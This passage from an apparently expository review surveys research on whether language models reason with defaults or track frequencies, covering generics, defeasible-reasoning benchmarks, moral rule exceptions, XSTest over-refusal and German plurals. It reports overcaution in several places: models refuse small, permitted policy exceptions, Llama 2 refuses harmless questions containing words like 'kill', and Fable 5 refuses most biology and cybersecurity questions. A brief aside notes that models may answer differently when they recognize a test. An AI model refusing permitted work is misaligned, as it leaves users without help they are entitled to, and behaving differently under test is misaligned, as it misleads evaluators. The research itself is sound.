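The models were not consistent classical reasoners either, because their agreement with the generics also fell after a supporting example, such as the fact that owls fly, and after irrelevant facts. Mixtral accepted fewer than 10 percent of the abstract generics after a supporting example. On the ordinary generics, agreement fell below 50 percent for four models after an irrelevant fact. OpenHermes was the most stable, with agreement above 85 percent after irrelevant facts in both sets.

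Neither frequency tracking nor a default predicts this, since penguins hardly change the share of birds that fly, and owls and lions don't lower it. Perhaps the models treated a repeated question as a sign that the user disagreed with the first answer. Repeating the question with nothing in between would test that. Given these results, a model that stops calling lying wrong after someone mentions poker might have done the same after an unrelated remark about the weather.

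### Strengthening and weakening a conclusion

New information can also make a conclusion more or less credible without overturning it. Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, built roughly 95,000 questions on this and tested 12 models. In one example, the premises are that cats sleep in trees and that a "Wumox" is a cat, and the conclusion is that Wumoxes sleep in trees. Given one more piece of information, the model classifies the conclusion as more likely, less likely or unaffected. The table gives two models' accuracy on each type of question.

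| Added information | Expected effect | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards are cats and sleep in trees | More likely | 1% | 100% |
| Koalas are not cats and sleep in trees | More likely | 0% | 94% |
| Cheetahs are cats and do not sleep in trees | Less likely | 78% | 94% |
| Dogs are not cats and do not sleep in trees | No effect | 100% | 0% |
| Cats sleep in beds | No effect | 100% | 2% |

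The best overall score was about 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Llama 3 achieved this score but almost never labeled irrelevant facts as irrelevant. GPT-4 had the opposite problem and answered "no impact" on about 60 percent of the questions.

GPT-4's errors resemble those that default reasoning might produce. If someone has already said that cats sleep in trees, leopards that do so are expected and cheetahs that don't are surprising. Allaway and McKeown suggest that GPT-4 may have been reacting to the word "not" in the cheetah questions. That can't fully explain the errors, because the sentences about dogs also contain "not" and GPT-4 judged all of them irrelevant. But GPT-4 may just prefer the answer "no impact". People do count the leopards as support, so if GPT-4 was applying a default, it was applying it more rigidly than they do.

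Some of the answers that Allaway and McKeown count as correct are also less certain than others. Human annotators agreed with these answers on 79 percent of 390 questions, and on 96 percent when the koala and cheetah types were left out. Some of the disagreement concerned exceptions that include their own explanation, such as "moose that have lost their teeth" for "moose have teeth". A person can reasonably think that these moose don't affect what to expect of other moose.

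On one-step questions of the cheetah type, GPT-4 was 34 points less accurate when the exception was a real kind than when it was invented. Perhaps it more often had an explanation for the real exceptions, and a default survives an exception that has an explanation. Or it may already have known about the real exceptions from training, in which case they would not change a frequency estimate either. One could test these possibilities by inventing all the exceptions and explaining only half of them.

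### Newer models

Kirkpatrick and Sterken left the newer models to future work, but *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested some of them on related problems. Its nine models included GPT-5.1 and four versions of Gemma 4. The models read conversations about invented things. Each conversation begins with rules and then adds one fact at a time, and after each fact the model has to say whether a certain conclusion holds. A program computes the correct answers.

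The models were much better at keeping a conclusion than at withdrawing it. In the default-reasoning conversations, when GPT-5.1 had accepted a conclusion and a new fact defeated it, the model gave the correct new answer only 3.5 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini did so 20 percent of the time, although it labeled the new fact as weakening the conclusion in 95 percent of these cases, so it could recognize the problem and still repeat the conclusion. A model might likewise describe a moral exception correctly without changing its moral judgment.

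Qwen3-32B had the same problem when it answered directly, with accuracy 67 percentage points lower for defeating facts than for supporting ones. When it could reason at length first, the difference shrank to about one point. This is the reverse of the average loss that Kirkpatrick and Sterken found, but most of their models had no special training in long reasoning. Such training isn't always enough, since GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model too. (Whether written reasoning reveals how a model reached its answer is a further question.)

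Sadhu and colleagues also measured how confidence changed with the number of steps between a new fact and the conclusion in a hierarchy of kinds. With more steps, Gemma-4-31B and two Llama models became less confident in the correct answer, while GPT-5.1 became slightly more confident. Confidence would fall with each step if a model multiplied probabilities along the chain, but not if it simply applied the rules. However, long chains are also harder to follow, which could explain the decline even if the models didn't use probabilities.

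A good exception must also be neither too narrow nor too broad. Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026) illustrate this in *DeFAb* with a theory that predicts that all birds fly, and a penguin that doesn't. If we exempt only that penguin, we will be wrong about the next one, and if we exempt all birds, we lose the correct predictions about sparrows. Two of the six model deployments they tested solved all 336 tasks, which come from a database about genes. But only 36 of the tasks asked for an exception, and a model could pass those by exempting only the observed case. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a model would extend an exception to similar cases, just as a model that knows floods excuse Mara might not excuse her during a quarantine. Cooper and colleagues are developing a version that tests whether models extend exceptions correctly.

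### Common properties and characteristic ones

Other researchers test which generics a model accepts, which can distinguish frequency from normality more clearly. Most Canadians are right-handed, but people reject "Canadians are right-handed", just as they reject "books are paperbacks".

One approach uses the probabilities that models assign to text. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) compared naturally occurring generics with versions that begin with "all", "most" or "some". For three Mistral models, "all" and "most" were each the best match for about 40 percent of the generics, and "some" for about 20 percent, so no single proportion fits them all. Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues later used similar comparisons on thousands of sentences to argue that generics don't encode quantities at all (*Generics are not quantificational*, 2026). Even if that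 is right about what generics mean, a model could still accept or reject them by estimating how common the property is.

In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026; first presented in 2024) tested whether language models distinguish properties that are part of what a thing is, such as an airplane's wings, from properties that are merely common, such as its passengers. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated "airplanes have wings" at 2.9, and at 2.6 when the sentence began "because they are airplanes". The same addition lowered the rating for "airplanes have passengers" from 1.8 to 0.6. After adjusting for how common each property is, Hu and colleagues found that six older models barely distinguished the two kinds of property, GPT-3.5 did so only weakly, and GPT-4 did so clearly. They measured the older models by the similarity of internal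 representations and the GPT models by direct questions, so only the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is a like-for-like comparison.

Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, repeated the comparison with 12 models. Seven rated properties like laying eggs for ducks as significantly more characteristic than properties like having radios for cars, after adjusting for how common the models thought each property was. The difference was more than three points on a seven-point scale for the two 2026 models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. Most of the larger models also rejected "Canadians are right-handed". This is better evidence against simple frequency tracking than success with zarpies, because here a property's commonness and its connection to the kind predict different answers.

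But the prompt defined a characteristic property as one that the kind is disposed to have "whether or not every member does", so a model could apply the distinction when given this definition and ignore it otherwise. Abassy and colleagues therefore tested whether the ratings predicted which generics the models accepted. On 64 generics from earlier psychological research, how common a property is and how well it identifies the kind explained only 3 to 24 percent of the variation in acceptance for most of the larger and reasoning models. Adding how characteristic and how striking the property is raised this to between 33 and 50 percent, though strikingness contributed little to the increase. On 582 naturally occurring generics, how characteristic the property is had a consistent but small effect, and the best predictor of acceptance was whether the model judged the sentence factually accurate.

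## Tests with moral rules and their exceptions

A model that accepts "birds fly" despite penguins may still refuse to make an exception to a rule, for example by turning away a customer whose shirt arrived torn. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) compared how 303 people and 13 models decide such cases, where someone has a rule to apply and a reason to break it. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and date from 2024 and 2025.

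### Torn shirts and expensive flour

The study used ten scenarios, each with a policy and a case that violates it. In one, a shirt company takes shirts back only in their original condition, and a customer asks to return a shirt that arrived torn. In another, someone is buying flour for a friend's birthday cake. The friend said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs more. Each scenario had six versions, which mostly differed in how far the case departed from the policy or how good the excuse was. The price of the flour, for example, ranged from $10.01 to $25. Each participant answered one randomly chosen version of every scenario, and about 50 people judged each of the 60 versions.

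People often made exceptions. Of those who saw the relevant versions, 72.7 percent accepted the torn shirt, and 92.3 percent bought the flour when it cost one cent too much. When someone had fainted on the sidewalk ahead, 83.3 percent would run a red light to help. Fewer people made exceptions when the violation was larger. For example, 59.6 percent would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles beyond the delivery limit, but only 9.4 percent would deliver one 15 miles beyond it.

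The models refused nearly every time, however small the violation. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people did in all 60 combinations, Anthropic's Claude models in 58, Meta's Llama models in 55 and Google's Gemini models in 48. OpenAI's o1 refused one return because the shirt was not in its original condition, without mentioning that the shirt had arrived that way.

Two features of the design may make the models look more rigid than they are. The researchers set most of the models to always give their most probable answer, so a model that favored "no" by only 60 to 40 would still answer "no" in every trial. Also, "no" was the answer that followed the policy in all ten scenarios, and none of them included a case that met the policy's terms, such as flour for $9. A model with a habit of answering "no" would therefore seem rigid. Such a habit would be surprising, since many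 of the models that Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested leaned toward "yes", but researchers could check for it by asking "Do you reject the return?"

People's answers are also an imperfect standard. Among the versions of the shirt scenario, people most often refused to take back a shirt that had arrived ripped in half, and next most often one that had arrived folded. A customer who receives a ripped shirt has a strong claim to a refund, so perhaps some people judged by the amount of damage and not by who caused it. With only about 50 people per version, chance may also have affected the order.

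### What the refusals are evidence of

A good default would not lead to these refusals. A shop presumably wants shirts back in their original condition because it doesn't want to pay for damage that customers cause. That reason doesn't apply if the shirt was already torn when the shop sent it. A default learner that understood the policy would accept the return, just as one that understood the village's ban on taking grain would excuse Mara when the keeper was in quarantine. The flour is less clearly an exception, because nothing has cancelled the friend's request. But the friend wanted to avoid overspending, and someone who understood this would treat $10.01 differently from $25.

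A model that gave the most common human verdict would not produce the refusals either. It would buy the flour for $10.01, for instance, because most people do. However, frequency tracking concerns the verdicts in the training data, which may differ from the survey answers of 303 Americans. Developers train models to follow instructions, so when the instructions in a training example include a policy, the preferred answer probably applies it in most cases. A contextual tally that treated the torn shirt as one more case with a stated policy would then refuse the return. The study is therefore evidence that these models do not reproduce people's usual verdicts on such cases, but it is not evidence against frequency tracking in general.

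A company policy also differs from a moral norm. A company can decide that its policy has no exceptions, and an agent who then makes one, even a kind one, has misapplied the policy. Deciding that every lie is wrong doesn't make it so. An agent may also lack the authority to waive someone else's rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may keep closer to policy than the laypeople in their survey. So a model that refuses to make an exception for the torn shirt could still allow a lie that saves a life.

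The researchers tried to make the models more flexible by asking them to apply an ethical theory, but this mostly failed. When prompted to consider consequences, GPT-4o refused to spend the extra cent because the friend might be upset. When prompted to consider duties, it refused because following the friend's instruction was a duty, and under virtue ethics it refused because buying the flour would be untrustworthy. One reason may be that the researchers scored only responses that began with "yes" or "no", so GPT-4o had already answered before it wrote anything about ethics.

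Having GPT-4o-mini reason step by step about the policy and the exception before deciding brought its refusal rates slightly closer to people's. The average difference fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. The number of combinations with a significant difference fell from 60 to 51, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the step-by-step version had only ten trials per combination, compared with 1,000 for the original, and differences are harder to detect in a small sample. The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length without being asked, were also much stricter than people.

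A newer model handled a similar case in a way that a yes-or-no question would miss. One of the ten scenarios concerns an airline customer with a cheap ticket that does not allow changes. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of a benchmark with the same kind of problem, in which the expected answer was to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the customer to a better cabin, which the rules allowed, and then changed the flight. It helped the customer without making an exception. This requires some understanding of what a policy forbids, but does not show when the model would break one. (Newer models may also recognize such scenarios as tests and answer differently for that reason.)

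### Training on people's answers

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, had a much larger effect. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues trained the models on people's answers to one scenario at a time, either as only "yes" or "no" or with the person's explanation added. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between each model's refusal rates and people's.

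| Model | No fine-tuning | Yes-or-no answers | Answers with explanations | Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o did much better when trained on explained answers than on bare ones, even though the researchers used only 50 explained answers per scenario and 303 bare ones. The comparison covers few scenarios because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets under its usage policies. It accepted bare answers for four scenarios and explained answers for five. The researchers trained Gemini on 303 examples of each kind for each of the ten scenarios, and it did slightly better with the bare answers. The GPT-4o results therefore support the view that models need to learn people's reasons as well as their verdicts, but the Gemini results do not.

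The bare answers came from the same 303 people whose refusal rates served as the standard, so a perfect tally of those answers would have brought the difference close to zero. Neither model's difference was that small. A tally that sorts cases by scenario cannot account for the last column, because answers about flour contain no counts for airline tickets. A tally with broader categories could account for it if its counts showed that people usually say yes when the violation is small and the excuse is good.

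Each training example gave the verdict before the explanation, so the explanations cannot have helped GPT-4o reason its way to a verdict. They must have changed the network during training in a way that also affected the first word of its answers. GPT-4o may have learned what makes an exception reasonable, or it may have learned to imitate the people who took the survey. After fine-tuning, the models' explanations closely resembled people's in content and style, with remarks such as "It's only a penny more". A model that imitates an easygoing survey participant would also be more lenient about airline tickets, even if it had learned nothing new about exceptions.

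The researchers did rule out the simpler possibility that the models had only learned to refuse less often. They compared the models' refusal rates with people's after shuffling the six versions of the scenarios into every possible order, and no shuffled order matched better than the real one. The models were therefore responding to differences between the versions. But a model imitating a survey participant would also do this. One could test for imitation by fine-tuning a model on the same people's casual remarks about an unrelated subject and checking whether it became more lenient about policies.

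Oddly, after training on explained answers, Gemini matched people better on scenarios it had not trained on than on the one it had trained on. Averaging may partly explain this, since nine different fine-tuned models judged each new scenario. If the researchers averaged the nine refusal rates before comparing them with people's, errors in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

### Rules with a known purpose

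An earlier study, *When to Make Exceptions*, varied whether breaking a rule would defeat its purpose. Its 148 short cases involve three rules, which forbid cutting in line, interfering with a neighbor's property, and doing a cannonball into a summer camp's pool. The researchers invented the last rule, so no model could have read verdicts on it. In some of the cannonball cases, the camp has the rule because splashes would ruin the children's art beside the pool, and in others because the noise would distract the children.

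People took both the purpose and the stakes into account. When the ban on cannonballs was meant to protect the art, only 32 percent would allow one by a child who makes a big splash but never a loud noise. Quietness would be a much better excuse if the ban were meant to prevent noise. In a case where the ban did have that purpose, 70 percent would allow a cannonball by a child escaping from a bee. With the more familiar rule about waiting in line, 88 percent would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go first, but 5 percent would let someone go first whose flight leaves in three hours.

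Most of the models made nearly all their mistakes in one direction. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had kept to the rule in 98.5 percent of the cases where it disagreed with the majority of people. For Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, the figure was 97.7 percent. Two smaller models almost always erred toward allowing people to break the rule. InstructGPT matched the majority in 64 percent of all cases, compared with the 61 percent that a model would have matched by always keeping to the rule.

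The researchers then had InstructGPT answer questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose before it gave a verdict. Its errors became more balanced, but its accuracy rose only to 66 percent. On a 100-point score that takes both kinds of error into account, it got 54 for the invented rule, while random guessing got 48. InstructGPT may have had trouble judging whether an act was compatible with a rule's purpose. When asked this directly, it scored lower than random guessing on the same kind of measure.

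InstructGPT's explanations were similar to o1's remark about the shirt. In 79 percent of them, it quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances. It even forbade a cannonball when there was no art class to disturb. Under the default explanation, InstructGPT would have a default but no grasp of its exceptions, which is hard to distinguish from a strict rule. Under frequency tracking, it could have classified each case by the rule mentioned in it and ignored the rest. These results come from 2022 models and provide little evidence about current ones.

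Models were better at inventing circumstances that would change a verdict. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) started from ordinary acts that have a "default commonsense moral judgment". For example, setting a fire is dangerous. A model had to supply a context that made the act more acceptable, such as a barbecue, or less acceptable, such as revenge, and explain why. The researchers trained a small model on GPT-3's suggestions, had it generate new ones, and repeatedly trained it on the best of these. Human raters accepted 56 percent of GPT-3's first suggestions and 71 percent of the final model's. The published collection, which the researchers filtered more strictly, has 578,000 contexts for 115,000 acts. Raters accepted about 86 percent of the contexts they checked.

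A model doesn't need a normic default to think of a barbecue as an excuse for a fire. People often write about fires at barbecues without objecting to them, so a contextual tally could supply the same example. The "default" judgments in the collection also came from short rules of thumb written by crowd workers, and may simply be the most common judgments. Under a default, only exceptions need explaining, so it would help to know which contexts a model explains without being asked. Rao and colleagues required an explanation for every context, so their collection can't show this.

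### Refusals triggered by words

A model can also apply a rule to a case that only sounds like a violation. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. It also includes 200 dangerous questions for comparison, one of them about killing a person. Meta's Llama 2 completely refused 38 percent of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22 percent. GPT-4 completely refused 6 percent and partly refused 2 percent. Both models refused nearly all the dangerous questions.

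Röttger and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 had learned crude associations with certain words. If "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, the model may have learned to refuse whenever it saw the word. It would then be tracking frequencies, but with very poor categories, like someone who tallies the village records and excuses people whenever the word "flood" appears. But Meta has not published the training data, so the researchers could not count how often "killing" appeared in each kind of request.

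Stopping a program is not an exception to a rule against killing, because nobody dies. Questions about video games are closer to the lies in Bluffing, where an act that is normally wrong is part of a game. Llama 2 completely refused 24 of 25 questions that placed something dangerous in a safe setting such as a game. Word associations don't fully explain this, because the model usually identified the setting. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to help with killing "whether in a video game or in real life", treating the setting as irrelevant when it should have made a difference.

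The 38 percent figure also depended on the instructions Meta originally placed before each conversation, which emphasized safety. Without them, Llama 2 completely refused only 14 percent of the harmless questions. Both tests used the same questions, so the refusals cannot have depended on the words in the questions alone. A contextual tally could still explain the change by counting the instructions as part of the context.

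Such refusals had become rare in Anthropic's own tests by 2026. In November 2025, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives figures for several later models on an updated test that covers seven languages. It reports results with and without the standard instructions that the models receive on claude.ai.

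| Model | Harmless requests refused, without instructions | Harmless requests refused, on claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, without instructions | Harmful requests handled safely, on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

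As with Llama 2, the added instructions made every model refuse more harmless requests, but they also made every model safer on harmful ones. A model that refused because of a few alarming words could not do this well on both kinds of request. A contextual tally with good categories could, and so could a model with a default and a good grasp of its exceptions.

Low averages can hide problems in particular areas. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals from Fable 5 on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions, far more than the table suggests. The table's figures exclude the separate safeguards that Anthropic adds in those areas, and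 a refusal from a safeguard does not show how the model itself judges a request.

### Predictions that remain untested

The table below matches the tests from the village example with the closest studies of real models. The first two tests are by far the most common.

| Test | Closest study | What the study leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, stated | Dangerous questions from Röttger and colleagues | Both explanations predict a refusal |
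| Flood, stated | Cases about cutting in line in *When to Make Exceptions*; policy scenarios from DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues | Both explanations allow for familiar exceptions |
| Weather unstated, and silence is no clue to it | None of these | Requires control over the training data |
| Dry day, keeper in quarantine | Invented pool rule in *When to Make Exceptions* | Tested only on models from 2022 |
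| Dry day with a comet | Irrelevant stories from Shaw and colleagues | Whether the stories also affect cases with a real excuse |
| Weather unstated, after 9,000 silent flood records | None of these | Requires control over the training data |
| Verdict that needs explaining | None; Rao and colleagues required explanations in both directions | Which verdicts a model explains unprompted |
| Report owed after a flood | None of these | Whether a model distinguishes an excused violation from an act that needed no excuse |

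Nobody seems to have run the last two tests. Researchers could begin with ordinary prompts that ask a model what other facts are needed to judge an act, or what someone who made a justified exception should do afterward. They would also need unfamiliar cases to rule out imitation of human writing.

The invented pool rule is the easiest test to repeat with current models. Researchers could present the same case of a quiet child making a big splash twice, once where the ban protects the art and once where it prevents noise. A model that classified cases by the rule alone would give the same verdict both times. If a model's verdict changed with the ban's purpose, it would be doing something that InstructGPT could not do reliably. That would still not show that the model has a default, because it could be generalizing from other rules, as in the case of Mara and the quarantine.

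## Experiments that separate frequency from the default

A default is easiest to detect when it gives the rarer answer, as it did for the unmarked case in the village that mostly recorded floods. If the default is "wrong" and most training cases are also labeled "wrong", a network that outputs "wrong" could be tracking frequencies or applying the default.

Success on such a test is more informative than failure, because a network that fails might still be able to learn a default that most cases support. The default also has to be rare among similar cases, not just overall. Otherwise, a network could get the right answer by counting outcomes in similar cases. Linguists have argued since the 1990s about a case that seems to meet these conditions.

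### A rare German plural

The English past tense does little to separate frequency from the default. The ending -ed looks like a default because it goes on new verbs such as "fax", but it is also by far the most common ending. German nouns have five plural endings, counting no ending as one of them, and none covers a majority of nouns. Marcus, Brinkmann and colleagues (1993) estimated in a conference paper, *German Inflection*, that only 7.2 percent of nouns take -s. These nouns are also used infrequently, so -s accounts for only 1.9 percent of noun occurrences.

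The full study, *German inflection* (1995), argues that -s is the default even though few nouns take it. It goes on surnames (the Manns), shortened words, imitations of sounds and many foreign words, which have little in common except that no memorized pattern covers them. The plural of "Kadett" is "Kadetten" when it means a cadet, but "Kadetts" when it means the car model. On this view, speakers add -s to any noun unless memory supplies another form. That makes -s a minority default, although a weaker one than the default about lying, because a harmless lie needs an explanation and saying "Kadetten" does not.

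For the 1993 paper, 40 adults from northern Germany rated plurals of 24 invented nouns. Half of the nouns rhymed with many existing ones, and half, such as "Plaupf", sounded odd. Each noun appeared as an ordinary word, a foreign word or a surname. If people generalize only by similarity, every plural ending should sound worse on the odd nouns, but a default ending should sound better on them because fewer remembered nouns compete with it. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

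| Noun presented as | Best other ending, familiar sound | Best other ending, odd sound | -s, familiar sound | -s, odd sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Foreign word | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Surname | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The surnames are weak evidence that -s is the default, even though -s seems to do best on them. Surnames nearly always take -s, so a contextual tally with a category for surnames would choose it too. Marcus and colleagues grant that a network could learn this if its input marked which nouns were names. They think such a network still couldn't learn that -s suits odd-sounding ordinary nouns, because it would have seen so few examples of -s. The ratings for ordinary words therefore matter most, and they show a modest effect. The rating for -s rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on odd nouns, still slightly but not significantly below the best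 other ending.

### How people and a network handled the same nouns

McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, asked 150 German speakers to supply the plurals of the same 24 neuter nouns. They also trained a neural network on 11,243 real nouns, holding some back for testing. One part of the network took in a noun's gender and letters, and another produced the plural. They trained the network 25 times because results can depend on its random starting values. The table shows the percentage of the time that people and the network used each of the four main endings.

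| Ending | People, familiar sound | People, odd sound | Network, familiar sound | Network, odd sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -e | 45.3 | 44.7 | 68.3 | 91.7 |
| -(e)n | 25.0 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| -er | 17.4 | 6.7 | 21.7 | 2.7 |
| -s | 4.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The network followed context-conditional frequency, meaning how common an ending is among similar nouns. It used -e for the invented nouns, even though -(e)n is slightly more common in the whole collection, at 37 percent against 34. The ending -e appears on 52 percent of the neuter nouns and 73 percent of the nouns that rhyme with the invented ones.

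The network also used -e *more* on the odd nouns, so its fallback for unfamiliar words was the common ending. It did this so consistently partly because its training gave each real noun a single correct plural. A network that must give one answer does best by choosing the most likely one.

The people's answers cast doubt on -s as the default. They used -s about two percentage points more often on odd nouns, but they used -(e)n almost ten points more often. If a gain on unfamiliar words marks a default, then German has at least two, and one of them, -(e)n, is common. Ratings didn't settle the matter, because in a third of cases people rated a plural they had not produced above their own.

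McCurdy and colleagues suggest that the surnames in the original experiment may have made -s sound better on the other nouns. The newer study showed nouns in isolation, and Marcus and colleagues could object, as they did to an earlier study, that this invites speakers to treat a noun as an ordinary word and give it the plural ending of similar words. This objection may explain why -s was so rare in the new answers, but not why -(e)n gained so much more on the odd nouns.

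Other studies have reached similar conclusions. Zaretsky (2021) analyzed 585 speakers' answers for the same nouns and concluded that a single mechanism explains them better than a separate default rule. Penke and Krause (2002), in *German Noun Plurals*, found that an ending can be regular without being the default.

For a test of moral verdicts, this dispute is a warning about using natural examples. The network's failure to extend -s would be good evidence of frequency tracking if everyone agreed that -s was the default. As things stand, the network simply differed from people. A researcher who wants to know whether a network can learn a rare default should therefore build the default into the training data. (This network was also much smaller than a language model, and it saw only letters and gender, with no sentences or meanings.)

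### Rules and analogies in a language model

*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) examines how GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public, turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in -able nearly always take -ity ("availability") and those in -ish take -ness ("selfishness"), but those in -ive and -ous vary between the two. The researchers invented 50 adjectives with each of these four endings, checked that none occurred in the training text, and recorded which noun GPT-J gave the higher probability.

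They then fitted two much simpler models to the same training text. The rule model extracts rules such as "after -tive, add -ity", scores each one by how often it holds, and applies the best-scoring rule that fits. The analogy model instead stores the known words, adds up how similar the new adjective is to those that take -ity and to those that take -ness, and chooses the ending with the higher total. Each model had one version that counted every distinct word once and another that counted every occurrence. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each version agreed with GPT-J.

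| Adjective ending | Rules, distinct words | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, distinct words | Analogy, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

Regular endings can't separate the explanations, just as familiar lies can't separate frequency tracking from a default. On variable endings, the analogy model that counts every occurrence of a word best predicted GPT-J's choices. For the invented word "pepulative", the rule model chose "pepulativity" because most known adjectives in -lative take -ity. But for the similar word "manipulative", the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J and the analogy model that counts occurrences both chose -ness for "pepulative".

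Hofmann and colleagues say their findings refute the hypothesis that GPT-J uses rules for these words. The table alone doesn't support so strong a claim. For -ive, the best model's lead over the better rule model isn't significant, and even the best model disagrees with GPT-J on about 30% of words, while guessing would produce 50% disagreement.

The stronger evidence comes from real words. GPT-J preferred the correct noun more strongly when that noun had occurred over 100 times in training than when it had occurred ten times or fewer, and this held for every ending, even the most regular. If GPT-J always built nouns like "selfishness" by rule, their frequency shouldn't matter, so it must store something about individual words. It could still have a rule and use it mainly for words it has rarely or never seen. Similarly, a model might be more confident when judging a lie to a friend than a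 lie to a notary because it has read more about friends, and still have a default that covers both.

The difference between counting distinct words and counting occurrences also matters for morality. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers about the invented adjectives. The version of the analogy model that counts distinct words predicted their choices best, matching the majority on 76 percent of the -ive words and 64 percent of the -ous words. GPT-J matched the majority on 63 and 50 percent, and the newer GPT-4 on only 44 and 40 percent. If one story about a kind lie appears on ten thousand websites, someone who counts distinct cases will count one harmless lie, while a network that counts occurrences will count ten thousand. Anyone who claims that a model's verdict matches "the frequency" in its training data therefore has to specify which count they mean.

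### Learning from training and learning from a prompt

An older paper, *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), compared generalizing from rules with generalizing from examples in a simpler setting. It tested transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on items with two features, only one of which predicted the label. The items were abstract, but lies can illustrate the design. Suppose a network learns that serious lies are wrong, whether told by letter or by phone, and that lies told by phone in a game are fine. It is then tested on a lie told by letter in a game. A network that relies on the predictive feature, whether the lie is serious or part of a game, outputs "fine", while a network that compares whole examples has no clear answer, because the new lie shares the letter with a wrong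 lie and the game with a harmless one.

Small transformers always used the predictive feature when they had learned the labels in training. When the labeled examples were in the prompt instead, the same kind of network compared whole examples and split its answers evenly. A language model with 70 billion parameters fell between these two patterns when it learned from a prompt, and one with a billion parameters behaved almost exactly as if it were comparing whole examples. The small transformers could also learn to use the predictive feature in a prompt if their training had required it.

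A network can rely on one feature without having a default. For example, a contextual tally that sorts lies by whether they occur in a game would pass this test. Later research also complicates the contrast. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which networks the size of GPT-2 did arithmetic by similarity to known cases rather than by rule. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found that the same network can generalize early in training and later go back to relying on memorized patterns. Still, a network may treat examples in a prompt differently from examples in its training data, so a test that uses only prompts can't replace a training experiment.

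### The average and the ideal of an invented hobby

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, used prompts but came closer to the question about norms. They told GPT-4 about a hobby called "glubbing" and listed how many hours each of 100 people spent on it, with an average of about 45. Each number had a grade from A+ to D−. The best grades went to high numbers in one version, low numbers in another, and numbers near the average in a third. The model then had to "pick a sample number of glubbing hours". In separate runs, they had it report the average to check that it had read the list correctly. They ran each version 100 times and repeated the experiment with a list that had two peaks.

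| Best grades go to | Average reported, one peak | Number picked, one peak | Average reported, two peaks | Number picked, two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More hours | 44.9 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 47.4 |
| Fewer hours | 45.0 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| Hours near the average | 45.0 | 45.0 | 44.9 | 45.0 |

The model's picks stayed near the average but shifted toward the ideal. When the distribution had one peak, the shift was about 8.5 hours if fewer hours were better but less than two if more hours were better, a difference the grades alone don't explain. When the researchers left out the grades or assigned them at random, the picks did not differ significantly from the list.

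Those controls matter because language models are bad at random choice. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reproduce a bell curve when asked to draw numbers from one, even with all its earlier draws in view. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. Poor sampling could make GPT-4's picks too similar to each other or too far from the average, but it doesn't explain why the picks moved in opposite directions when only the grades changed.

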